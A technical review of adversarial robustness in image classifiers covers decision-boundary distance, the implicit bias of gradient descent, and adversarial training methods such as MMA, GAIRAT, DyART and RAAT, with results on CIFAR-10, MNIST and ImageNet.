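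The example only compares two hand-built networks. The theorem covers every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the parameter-margin problem, if the data satisfy three conditions:

- Every training input has length √d.
- Each class contains at least a fixed share of the inputs.
- The number of inputs, m, is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

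The last condition requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular and limits how many there can be. The limit is about d/3 if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, but only about √d, up to a logarithmic factor, if their directions are random.

Under these conditions, a single vector z of length at most a constant times √(d/m) can change the label of every training input. The attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. For perpendicular inputs with m proportional to d, the length of z does not grow with d. Yet a network with one hidden unit per training input can classify the same data and withstand perturbations proportional to √d. For random inputs with m close to its limit, the length of z grows roughly like d^(1/4). When d is 10,000, that length is 10, compared with 100 for the perturbations the more robust network can withstand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

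The proof starts from the stationarity conditions, which make each hidden unit's weights a weighted sum of training inputs. Units that raise the score point towards positive inputs and away from negative ones, and units that lower it do the reverse. The vector z is the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, scaled by a small factor. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from a positive input reduces the signal to every score-raising unit and increases the signal to every score-lowering one. Some score-lowering units may be off, but the stationarity conditions limit how far below the threshold they are. The first part of the step brings these units to the threshold, and the rest takes the score from 1 to −1 or lower.

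The vector z is short because it combines small steps in m nearly perpendicular directions. The steps' effects on the score add up in proportion to m, while the length of z grows only like √m.

The result holds for any width and any starting point from which gradient flow fits the data, but only for training inputs. The limit on m also rules out most real datasets. Vardi and colleagues relax this limit by counting only the inputs whose score margin is exactly 1, though nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

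Their experiments went beyond the theorem, using up to d^1.5 random inputs in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000 (d^1.5 is about 32,000 when d is 1,000). In every setting, at least 92% of the training inputs had score margins within 10% of the smallest. A perturbation in the predicted direction, much shorter than √d, changed the labels of all of these inputs. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

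### Clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for test inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k round Gaussian clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The theorem allows fewer clusters when the centres are further from perpendicular or the noise is larger.

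With at least k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster, all two-layer ReLU networks at a stationary point have low test error with high probability, however many parameters they have. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the predicted label of almost every test input. Frei and colleagues also construct a network that has low test error and withstands perturbations of length √d/8 on almost all inputs.

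A linear classifier helps explain the difference. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are k = 100 clusters with perpendicular centres and negligible noise. The maximum-margin linear classifier adds up all the centres, with a minus sign for negative ones, so it is sensitive to changes in all 100 directions. Its boundary is √(d/k) = 10 from each centre, the best any linear classifier can do here. In the robust network, each hidden unit responds to only one cluster, and the boundary is 50 from each centre. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks remain sensitive to all the cluster directions, like the linear classifier, although they could represent the robust solution.

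In this setting, the fragile and robust networks both classify new inputs well, so good generalisation does not require a distant boundary. Training can still fail to find a robust network even when the network has as many parameters as the law of robustness requires.

The proof depends on the number of clusters, k, growing with d. If k stays fixed, √(d/k) is of the same order as √d, and the result no longer separates the trained networks from the robust one. The proof also requires the training set to be small enough that inputs from different classes don't mix near a cluster centre. Inputs that mixed this way would act like mislabelled examples, which the network would have to fit.

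The outcome can also change with the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on clustered data when the networks use a polynomial variant of the ReLU. So the negative results do not apply to all networks or all data. There is no general theorem for the deep networks used on images.

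### The nearest input and the average input

Even when training enlarges the smallest distance to the decision boundary, it can reduce the average distance. Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), call these the minimum and average margin, and count the distance of a misclassified input as negative.

Increasing the minimum distance to the boundary can reduce the average distance. Suppose the positive class has nine training inputs at (4, 0) and one at (0, 3), and the negative class has their mirror images through the origin. If a linear classifier without a bias term starts with zero weights, all the inputs have equal influence at first, so the first step of gradient descent points along the mean of the positive inputs. Yan and colleagues showed that this direction gives the largest average distance. It puts the common inputs 3.99 from the boundary and the rare one 0.25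 from it, an average of 3.61. Later the rare input has the most influence, and the weights turn towards the maximum-margin direction (3, 4). In that direction every input is 2.4 from the boundary, so the minimum distance is higher than after the first step, but the average is a third lower.

Wu and Yu observed this pattern when they trained logistic regression to separate MNIST's 0s from its 1s. The minimum distance rose towards that of a support vector machine. The average distance fell sharply in the first few passes through the data, then more slowly. They report similar trends for networks with one hidden layer and for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They note that the conflict disappears on highly symmetric data, and do not claim that it is universal. A penalty they designed to raise the average distance usually improved robust accuracy as well.

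The evidence is strongest for the linear classifiers, because their distances can be calculated exactly. For the other networks, Wu and Yu estimated the distance by dividing the score gap by a sampled local Lipschitz constant. Their estimates for the ordinary convolutional MNIST network are inconsistent with its robust accuracy. An L2 attack of length 2 left 87.5% of the images correctly classified. If that figure were accurate, the mean distance would be at least about 1.7, since the mean equals the area under the robustness curve. The reported mean is 1.01, so either the distance estimates were too low or the attack missed many successful perturbations.

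### Two training points on a line

Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a case in which the two kinds of margin agree at the end of training, but gradient descent takes extremely long to get there. The negative training input is x = −1 and the positive one is x = 1. The score is

Φ(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

and training adjusts the four parameters w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂. The best boundary is at x = 0, at distance 1 from both inputs. Gradient flow converges to the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which puts the boundary there.

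After enough training, the first unit is active only on the positive input and the second only on the negative one. Every step then increases w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and likewise moves w₂ down and b₂ up by a common amount. Between the two training points, the score is zero at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting values. With zero initial biases, it is half the sum of the initial w₁ and w₂. The denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, t, because the gradients of the exponential loss that Smorodinsky and colleagues use shrink as training proceeds. The boundary therefore approaches zero at a rate of 1/ln(t).

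Take initial weights w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.4, zero biases and a step size of 0.1. The numerator tends to 1.2, and the update rules give approximately:

| Steps | Boundary position x* | Smallest boundary distance | Parameter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

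The boundary starts in the best place only because the biases start at zero. Over the first 300 steps, the parameter margin rises to almost six times its initial value while the boundary moves closer to the positive input. The parameter margin and the boundary distance then both increase, but the distance would take about 10⁵² steps to reach 0.99.

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove the 1/ln(t) rate for almost all starting points that already classify both inputs correctly, with a fixed step size of at most 0.5. They also ran 10,000 simulations from a standard random initialisation, of which 2,368 learned to classify both inputs. The numerator tended to at least 1 in just over a tenth of these 2,368 runs, so the example above is more unbalanced than most.

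They argue, but have not proved, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster. The result also concerns the last part of the way to the best distance. A boundary at 82% of that distance is much more robust than those in the results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, so slow convergence alone does not explain why ordinary image networks are so easy to attack.

Larger steps might help. Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2019) that the margin of a linear model converges at a rate of log(t)/√t if the steps grow to compensate for the shrinking gradients. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a non-linear network such steps can overshoot and permanently turn off ReLU units.

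### Implicit bias during adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss, but the optimiser still has an implicit bias. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove this for linear classifiers on data that can be separated even under attack. Adversarial training by gradient flow converges to the weights with the smallest L2 norm that give every attacked training input a score margin of at least 1. But against an L-infinity attacker, the distance to the boundary depends on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

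For example, suppose every positive training input has a first coordinate of 1 and 100 further coordinates of 0.2, and every negative input has the opposite signs. Ordinary gradient descent learns weights proportional to these values. Each input's L2 distance to the decision boundary is then √5, or 2.24, but its L-infinity distance is only 5/21, or 0.24. Using the first coordinate alone would give an L-infinity distance of 1. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 raises the L-infinity distance only to 0.27. With a budget of 0.2, the 100 weak coordinates become useless, so their weights fall to zero and the distance reaches 1.

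Changing the optimiser can remove the mismatch. Coordinate descent, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, favours a small ‖w‖₁. So does gradient descent on a diagonal network, a linear classifier whose weights are each written as a difference of two squares. In simulations where all the true weights and all the input values mattered, these two methods and plain gradient descent generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, plain gradient descent had a robust gap more than 20 percentage points larger than the other two. A small ‖w‖₁ is not always better, however, as coordinate descent had no advantage when the true classifier used many coordinates but each input had few non-zero values.

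The theory does not determine which optimiser to choose for neural networks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish MNIST's 2s from its 7s with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, beat gradient descent by 4.1 points in robust test accuracy, although both reached 100% robust training accuracy. It also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its advantage was larger with bigger budgets and fewer training images.

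## Training methods that move the boundary away from the data

The implicit bias of gradient descent affects boundary distance only as a side effect. Adversarial training acts on it more directly, by penalising mistakes on inputs perturbed by up to a set limit. This limit is usually the same for every input, but the boundary distance varies, and whether an update moves the boundary away from an input depends on which of the two is larger.

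### Lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows how gradient descent can increase a single input's distance to the decision boundary. This is difficult in a deep network because the nearest boundary point changes with the weights. The method finds that point, holds it fixed and lowers the loss there.

The loss in their theorem is the score margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative where the network is right, positive where it is wrong and zero on the boundary. An update that makes it negative at the old boundary point puts that point on the correct side, so the boundary has moved outwards. For a small update in the L2 norm,

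increase in distance ≈ fall in loss at the nearest boundary point / steepness of the loss there

where the steepness is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (3, 4) is 4 away from the boundary and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). Raising b by 1 lowers the loss at that point by 1. The steepness is 5, so the distance grows by 1/5, to 4.2.

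This formula requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have. For these networks, Ding and colleagues prove that some change to the weights lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point, and that lowering this loss increases the input's distance to the boundary. Both results assume only one nearest boundary point. They also apply to one input at a time, so an update computed from a whole batch can still move the boundary closer to some inputs in the batch.

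### Budgets above and below the boundary distance

Fixed-budget adversarial training lowers the highest loss within the budget, which may occur far from the nearest boundary point. Suppose the loss of an image depends only on the length t of the perturbation and equals 2t − 2, so its boundary distance is 1. Each update in this table lowers the loss at the training budget:

| Training budget | Loss after the update | Loss at the budget | Boundary distance |
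|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4t − 3.5 | −1 → −1.5 | 1 → 0.875 |
| 1 | 2t − 2.4 | 0 → −0.4 | 1 → 1.2 |
| 2 | t − 0.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 1 → 0.5 |

An update is guaranteed to increase the distance only when the budget equals that distance. With a budget of 0.5, the distance fell, but a lower bound on it rose. The loss reached −1 at t = 0.5 before the update and at t = 0.625 after it. The boundary, where the loss is zero, lies beyond that point, so repeated updates that raise this bound eventually force the boundary outwards. With a budget of 2, the point where the loss reaches 2 moved from t = 2 to t = 2.5. The boundary lies before that point, so the point gives only an upper bound on the distance, and raising it does not stop the boundary from moving closer to the image.

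Ding and colleagues prove this pattern in general for the loss based on the score margin. For the cross-entropy loss, which most networks use, they show that the lower-bound result holds approximately, provided the budget is no larger than the distance at which softmax gives the true class a probability of one half. That distance is never greater than the distance to the decision boundary.

The theory predicts that training will work poorly if it starts with a large budget, because nearly every input is then close to the boundary. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 24/255. A network trained at the full budget from the start reached 10.9% clean accuracy, barely better than guessing. When they raised the budget from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

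They also measured how the distances of 500 training images to the decision boundary changed during L2 training with a fixed budget of 2.5. The average distance grew, and some images ended up more than 2.5 from the boundary. But 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of it at the end. Fixed-budget training had mostly increased the distance of images that were already fairly robust.

### MMA training and its results

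Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each image its own budget, which it sets to the current estimate of that image's boundary distance. The procedure for each batch is:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with projected gradient descent, using the distance stored for it from the previous pass as the budget.
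3. Search along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the label changes. If the attack succeeded, search closer to the image, and if it failed, search farther away.
4. Store the length of this perturbation as the new distance estimate. Use the boundary point for training only if the distance is below a chosen maximum, d_max.
5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the misclassified images, the correctly classified images and the boundary points. The correctly classified clean images have a weight of 1/3 and the boundary points 2/3.

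Step 5 includes clean images because, without them, the loss became so flat around each image that projected gradient descent often failed to find a good perturbation. The search in step 3 follows only one direction, so it may miss a nearer boundary point and overestimate the distance.

In the L2 experiment, MMA training with a d_max of 3 reduced the share of images within 0.05 of the boundary to 20.4%. *MMA Training* also compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks. The evaluation used 320 attacks on each test image, some computed on the network being tested and the rest on the 31 other networks in the comparison. The last column of the table averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight attack budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

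| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Fixed budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| MMA, d_max 20/255 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 28.9% |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 30.5% |

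MMA training's main advantage is that its one important setting, d_max, is easy to choose. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising the budget in fixed-budget training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. But at a test budget of 8/255, MMA training was less than one point better than fixed-budget training.

TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, was clearly better at small budgets and had the highest average in this table. Like the area under the robustness curve, this average reflects the mean boundary distance, with distances capped at 32/255. So TRADES had a larger mean distance than MMA training under these attacks, even though MMA explicitly maximises distance.

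### Smaller budgets or larger weights near the boundary

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, also gave each image its own budget, but their goal was to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They argue that a budget of 8/255 is impossible to satisfy for some images. For example, a training photograph of a bird may be so close to a possible photograph of a deer that a network robust around the bird must misclassify the deer.

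The evidence for this premise is mixed. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that classes in common image datasets are usually separated by more than twice the perturbation budget, so a classifier could be both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate on those images. But this measurement covers only images in the datasets, and the deer in Balaji and colleagues' example is not in the training set.

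The method starts with about ten passes at a fixed budget, because a new network makes so many mistakes that the individual budgets would immediately shrink. It then attacks each image at its current budget, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one. It moves the image's budget towards the largest of the three at which the attack fails, or towards the smallest if the attack succeeds at the other two. It trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.

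On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.1% to 63.9% and robust accuracy fell from 19.9% to 17.1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar corruptions also rose from 73.7% to 78.8%.

The trade-off was larger on ImageNet, where Balaji and colleagues compared their method with a fixed budget of 16/255 on a ResNet-50:

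| Test budget | Fixed budget | Individual budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The network with individual budgets was more accurate on clean images but had fewer images more than 12/255 from the boundary. This is evidence against a simple form of the distance claim, that moving the boundary farther from every image improves accuracy. The ImageNet attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, so they probably overestimate the distance from the images to both networks' boundaries.

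*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which treats images near the boundary in the opposite way. It keeps the same budget for every image but gives those near the boundary more weight in the loss. It measures distance by the number of steps projected gradient descent needs to change the label. The weights average 1, as *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, so extra weight near the boundary reduces the weight elsewhere. For example, raw weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. All the weights are 1 during an initial period of training.

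Neither MMA training nor GAIRAT did well under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that often finds adversarial examples that projected gradient descent misses. In the results Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18 network, GAIRAT had 37.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and MMA training had 37.2%. Adversarial training with a fixed budget and averaged weights reached 49.9%. MMA training had the highest clean accuracy of the three, at 85.5%. These figures come from several papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap in robust accuracy, but at about 12 points the gap is large.

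GAIRAT's weakness could come from giving less weight to distant images, whose robustness the network also has to maintain. Its step count is also a crude measure of distance. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of MAIL, a later reweighting method, found such measures unreliable and so replaced them with ones based on the network's class probabilities. MAIL reached 39.6% in the same comparison.

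### Measuring how fast the boundary moves

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the conflict between inputs that share an update. They measured how fast the boundary moves relative to each input. This speed is positive when the boundary moves away and negative when it approaches. It equals the rate at which the score margin rises at the nearest boundary point, divided by the margin's steepness there, as in the formula for MMA training.

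Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a penalty to the usual loss for each correctly classified image whose distance R is below a threshold:

penalty = (1/α) e^(−αR)

DyART's penalty is largest for images on the boundary, so training should favour those images when moving the boundary away from one image would bring it closer to another. To test this, Xu and colleagues computed one update with DyART and one with adversarial training, starting from the same network and batch. The DyART update moved the boundary closer to a smaller share of the images within 8/255 of it than the adversarial training update did. In one comparison, DyART was more robust than adversarial training and GAIRAT at every test budget, but had lower clean accuracy.

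DyART has several components, and Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which ones matter. They started from the simpler penalty of Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates distance with the linear formula and falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. They then added parts of DyART, including:

- a burn-in period of ordinary training before the penalty starts;
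- the exponential penalty;
- FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point and gives a more accurate distance.

All the networks were VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10. For each method, the table shows the version that performed best against APGD-CE, an improved form of projected gradient descent, at a test budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
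| Simple penalty | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple penalty with FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

A model trained with a simple penalty at a weight of 1,000 had a robust accuracy of 49.3% under APGD-CE, much higher than DyART's, but almost zero under AutoAttack. Nearly all of its test images were therefore still within 8/255 of the boundary. Training had made the short perturbations harder to find but had not removed them. DyART's robust accuracy was almost the same under both attacks.

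Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from calculating more accurately how the distance changes with the weights. The simple penalty treats the gradient length in the linear formula as constant during an update. Training can therefore raise the score gap and the steepness together without moving the boundary, much as multiplying every logit by ten would. Very large logits can also make APGD-CE fail by shrinking the cross-entropy gradient it follows. This explanation fits the results, but Brooks and colleagues did not test DyART with only the more accurate calculation removed.

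They also conclude that penalising small distances more heavily helps, but their results support this less well. With DyART's settings (α = 3 and a threshold of 16/255), the slope of the exponential penalty falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, so the penalty is almost a straight line. At a weight of 25, the exponential penalty did no better than the straight-line one. The large gain under APGD-CE came when they raised the weight to 1,000, a value they did not try with the straight-line penalty.

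### Too much distance in some directions

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by pushing the boundary too far from the data along some adversarial directions. For example, suppose cats occupy the positions from 0 to 2 on a line and dogs those from 3 to 5. Any boundary between 2 and 3 classifies both correctly. If training moves the boundary to 3.5, which is 1.5 away from the cat at 2, the network misclassifies the dogs between 3 and 3.5.

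Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds extra examples to the training set. Each helper example lies in the same direction from the original image as the attacked image, but farther away. It has a different label, usually the wrong class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to the attacked image. This stops the region with the original image's label from extending indefinitely in that direction. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this method had 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% in their own run of fixed-budget adversarial training.

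*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that the boundary was too far from the data along adversarial directions, and described this as a partial cause of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) added helper examples to existing methods for preventing robust overfitting. Those methods tend to lower clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. Adding the helper examples raised clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy.

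### Images that are already very close to the boundary

Wang and colleagues tested how much the perturbations on near-boundary images matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that an attack of at most 0.8/255 could flip. In some runs they reduced the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or zero, and in others they reduced those on the remaining images in the same way.

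Reducing the perturbations on boundary samples barely affected robust accuracy, but a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing them on the other images greatly weakened robustness, so most of the robustness came from images that were not already next to the boundary.

This agrees with Ding and colleagues' theorem. The budget is at least ten times a boundary sample's distance from the decision boundary, so training at full budget raises only an upper bound on that distance. Moving such a sample slightly further away also doesn't change robust accuracy at 8/255, because an image fails whether it is 0.1/255 or 0.8/255 from the boundary. The experiment supports smaller budgets near the boundary but provides less evidence about GAIRAT, since it varied the perturbations and not the sample weights.

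Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal features. In their ideal network, half of a perturbation would produce half of its full effect on the features in every layer. Their training method, RAAT, uses a smaller fixed budget for boundary samples. It also attacks two altered copies of the same image and mixes the results. The network is trained to match its prediction for the mix to the average of the predictions for the two clean copies, weighted in the same proportions as the mix.

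On a ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. All figures are averages over three runs. The improvements are modest, but they show that clean and robust accuracy can rise together.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set perturbation budgets by confidence, the probability that the network gives to an image's true class. Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack.

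They divided each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into groups by confidence and changed the perturbation budget of one group at a time. Raising the budget of the least confident quarter to 16/255 made catastrophic overfitting more likely, but raising it for the most confident quarter did not. With 32 smaller groups, lowering the budget of the least confident group from 8/255 to 4/255 improved clean accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by about 0.4 points under two attacks.

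Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG) sets the perturbation budget for each training image according to the network's confidence on that image. With its published settings, roughly the eight images with the lowest confidence in a batch get a budget of 4/255, the eight with the highest get 12/255, and the other images, about 112, stay close to 8/255. DDG also adjusts the training labels of misclassified images and penalises abrupt changes in the network's predictions.

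DDG's advantage over TDAT, the earlier method it builds on, also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.3% accuracy under a 50-step projected gradient attack, compared with 55.4% for TDAT, but under AutoAttack the two scored 48.08% and 48.06%. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the individual budgets, clean accuracy fell by 1.0 point and accuracy under a ten-step attack fell by 0.9 points, but they did not repeat this test with AutoAttack.

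### Robust accuracy at 8/255

Small networks trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 training images reach about 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues reached 51.7% on a PreActResNet-18 by combining their approach with another recent method, the best result among the 12 methods they compared on that network. A larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 52.1% with a variant of RAAT.

Networks with higher scores have trained on far more data. The DyART network that Ngnawé and colleagues found to be 63.9% robust trained on an additional 10 million generated images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% robustness with larger networks and generated data. The extra data and larger networks make it hard to tell how much of these scores comes from a better way of moving the boundary.

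## Whether larger training perturbations explore more of the input space

The methods in the previous section use perturbations to move the decision boundary. The coverage claim gives a different reason for training with a large budget, which is that it tests the model on more of the inputs it might meet later. This argument depends on four premises:

- A larger budget allows more varied inputs.
- The attack finds informative inputs among them.
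- Every perturbed input keeps the label of the original.
- Future inputs resemble the perturbed ones.

A similar argument holds for attackers, since a larger test budget gives them more places to search for a mistake. But it applies to a network that has finished training, so we can't infer from it whether larger training perturbations produce a better network.

### How much of the space training visits

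A larger perturbation budget ε allows far more inputs around each image. In the L-infinity norm, these inputs form a box with sides of length 2ε. For CIFAR-10 the box has 3,072 dimensions, so doubling ε multiplies its volume by 2^3072, or about 10^925, if we ignore the limits on valid colour values.

Adversarial training covers almost none of the input space. With 50,000 images and 100 passes through the data, it uses five million perturbed images, whether the budget is 8/255 or 16/255. Even if it could check every allowed perturbation of every training image, these would fill at most about 10^−3689 of the space of possible images at 8/255 and 10^−2764 at 16/255. Any benefit from larger perturbations therefore cannot come from the volume they cover.

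The claim is more plausible if we count only realistic images. For data with an intrinsic dimension of 20, doubling the radius multiplies the size of the region by about a million instead of 10^925. But Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations mostly leave the data manifold, so larger perturbations may add few realistic images.

A larger budget can also replace the old perturbations instead of adding to them. For each image, the attack keeps only the perturbation with the highest loss it finds. If the loss keeps rising with distance from the image, this perturbation lies at the edge of the box. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 then replaces moderate perturbations with large ones, and the network may no longer train on the moderate ones.

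The attack also needs more steps, or larger ones, to search a larger box as thoroughly as a smaller one. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255, which can move a colour value at most 14/255 from its random starting point. With a budget of 16/255, a value that starts near one end of its allowed range cannot reach the other end in those seven steps.

### Random search and gradient search

If coverage were all that mattered, random perturbations should work about as well as adversarial ones. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, tested a method between the two. It makes m random changes to each training image and trains on the version with the highest loss. For Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ, they show that the expected value of this highest loss is approximately

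loss on the original image + c σ g

Here g is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, and c is the expected value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 55σ. The table compares perturbations of this length, using the same linear approximation.

| Perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
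| Average over random perturbations | 0 |
| Worst of 4 random perturbations | 1.0 σg |
| Worst of 1,000,000 random perturbations | 4.9 σg |
| One step along the gradient | 55 σg |

The largest loss increase among a million random perturbations is less than a tenth of the increase from one step along the gradient. Trying more perturbations helps little, because the largest increase grows only like √(ln m), where m is the number tried. Doubling the perturbation size σ has the same effect as raising m from 4 to about 30.

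The attack finds inputs that random search would almost never find, which supports the premise that it finds informative ones. But it finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training on inputs perturbed in that direction penalises a steep loss. This is close to the distance claim, because at a given score margin, the boundary is farther away if the network's scores change more slowly.

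Gong and colleagues used the method mainly to improve clean accuracy. In their ImageNet tests, they set m to 4 and made the random changes with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% on a ResNet-50 and from 79.8% to 80.3% on a ResNet-101. The theorem for Gaussian noise does not cover CutMix, so these small gains don't test its explanation.

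In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) suggested that each perturbation in adversarial training points roughly towards the nearest part of the decision boundary. Training pushes that part away, so on the next pass the nearest part may lie in another direction. Random noise instead makes the network spread its limited capacity over all directions, including those in which the boundary is already distant. Nøkland offered this as speculation, but if it is correct, an attack could explore many directions even if the perturbed inputs do not resemble future ones.

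### How far apart the classes are

Adversarial training gives every perturbed image the label of the original. These labels can conflict if the perturbation budget is at least half the distance between two classes, because a point halfway between them can then receive both labels.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes in four image datasets by finding the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

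| Dataset | Usual budget | Class separation | Half the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual budgets are all well below the limit of half the separation, which is about 27/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN. Doubling the usual 8/255 budget would therefore stay within this limit for CIFAR-10 but not for SVHN. The distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images.

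Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, treat 0.212, the full separation of CIFAR-10, as half the separation, which would put the limit on the perturbation budget at 54/255 instead of 27/255.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. Suppose two classes are 54/255 apart and an attacker moves an image by 20/255. The attacked image is at most 20/255 from its own class and at least 34/255 from the other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

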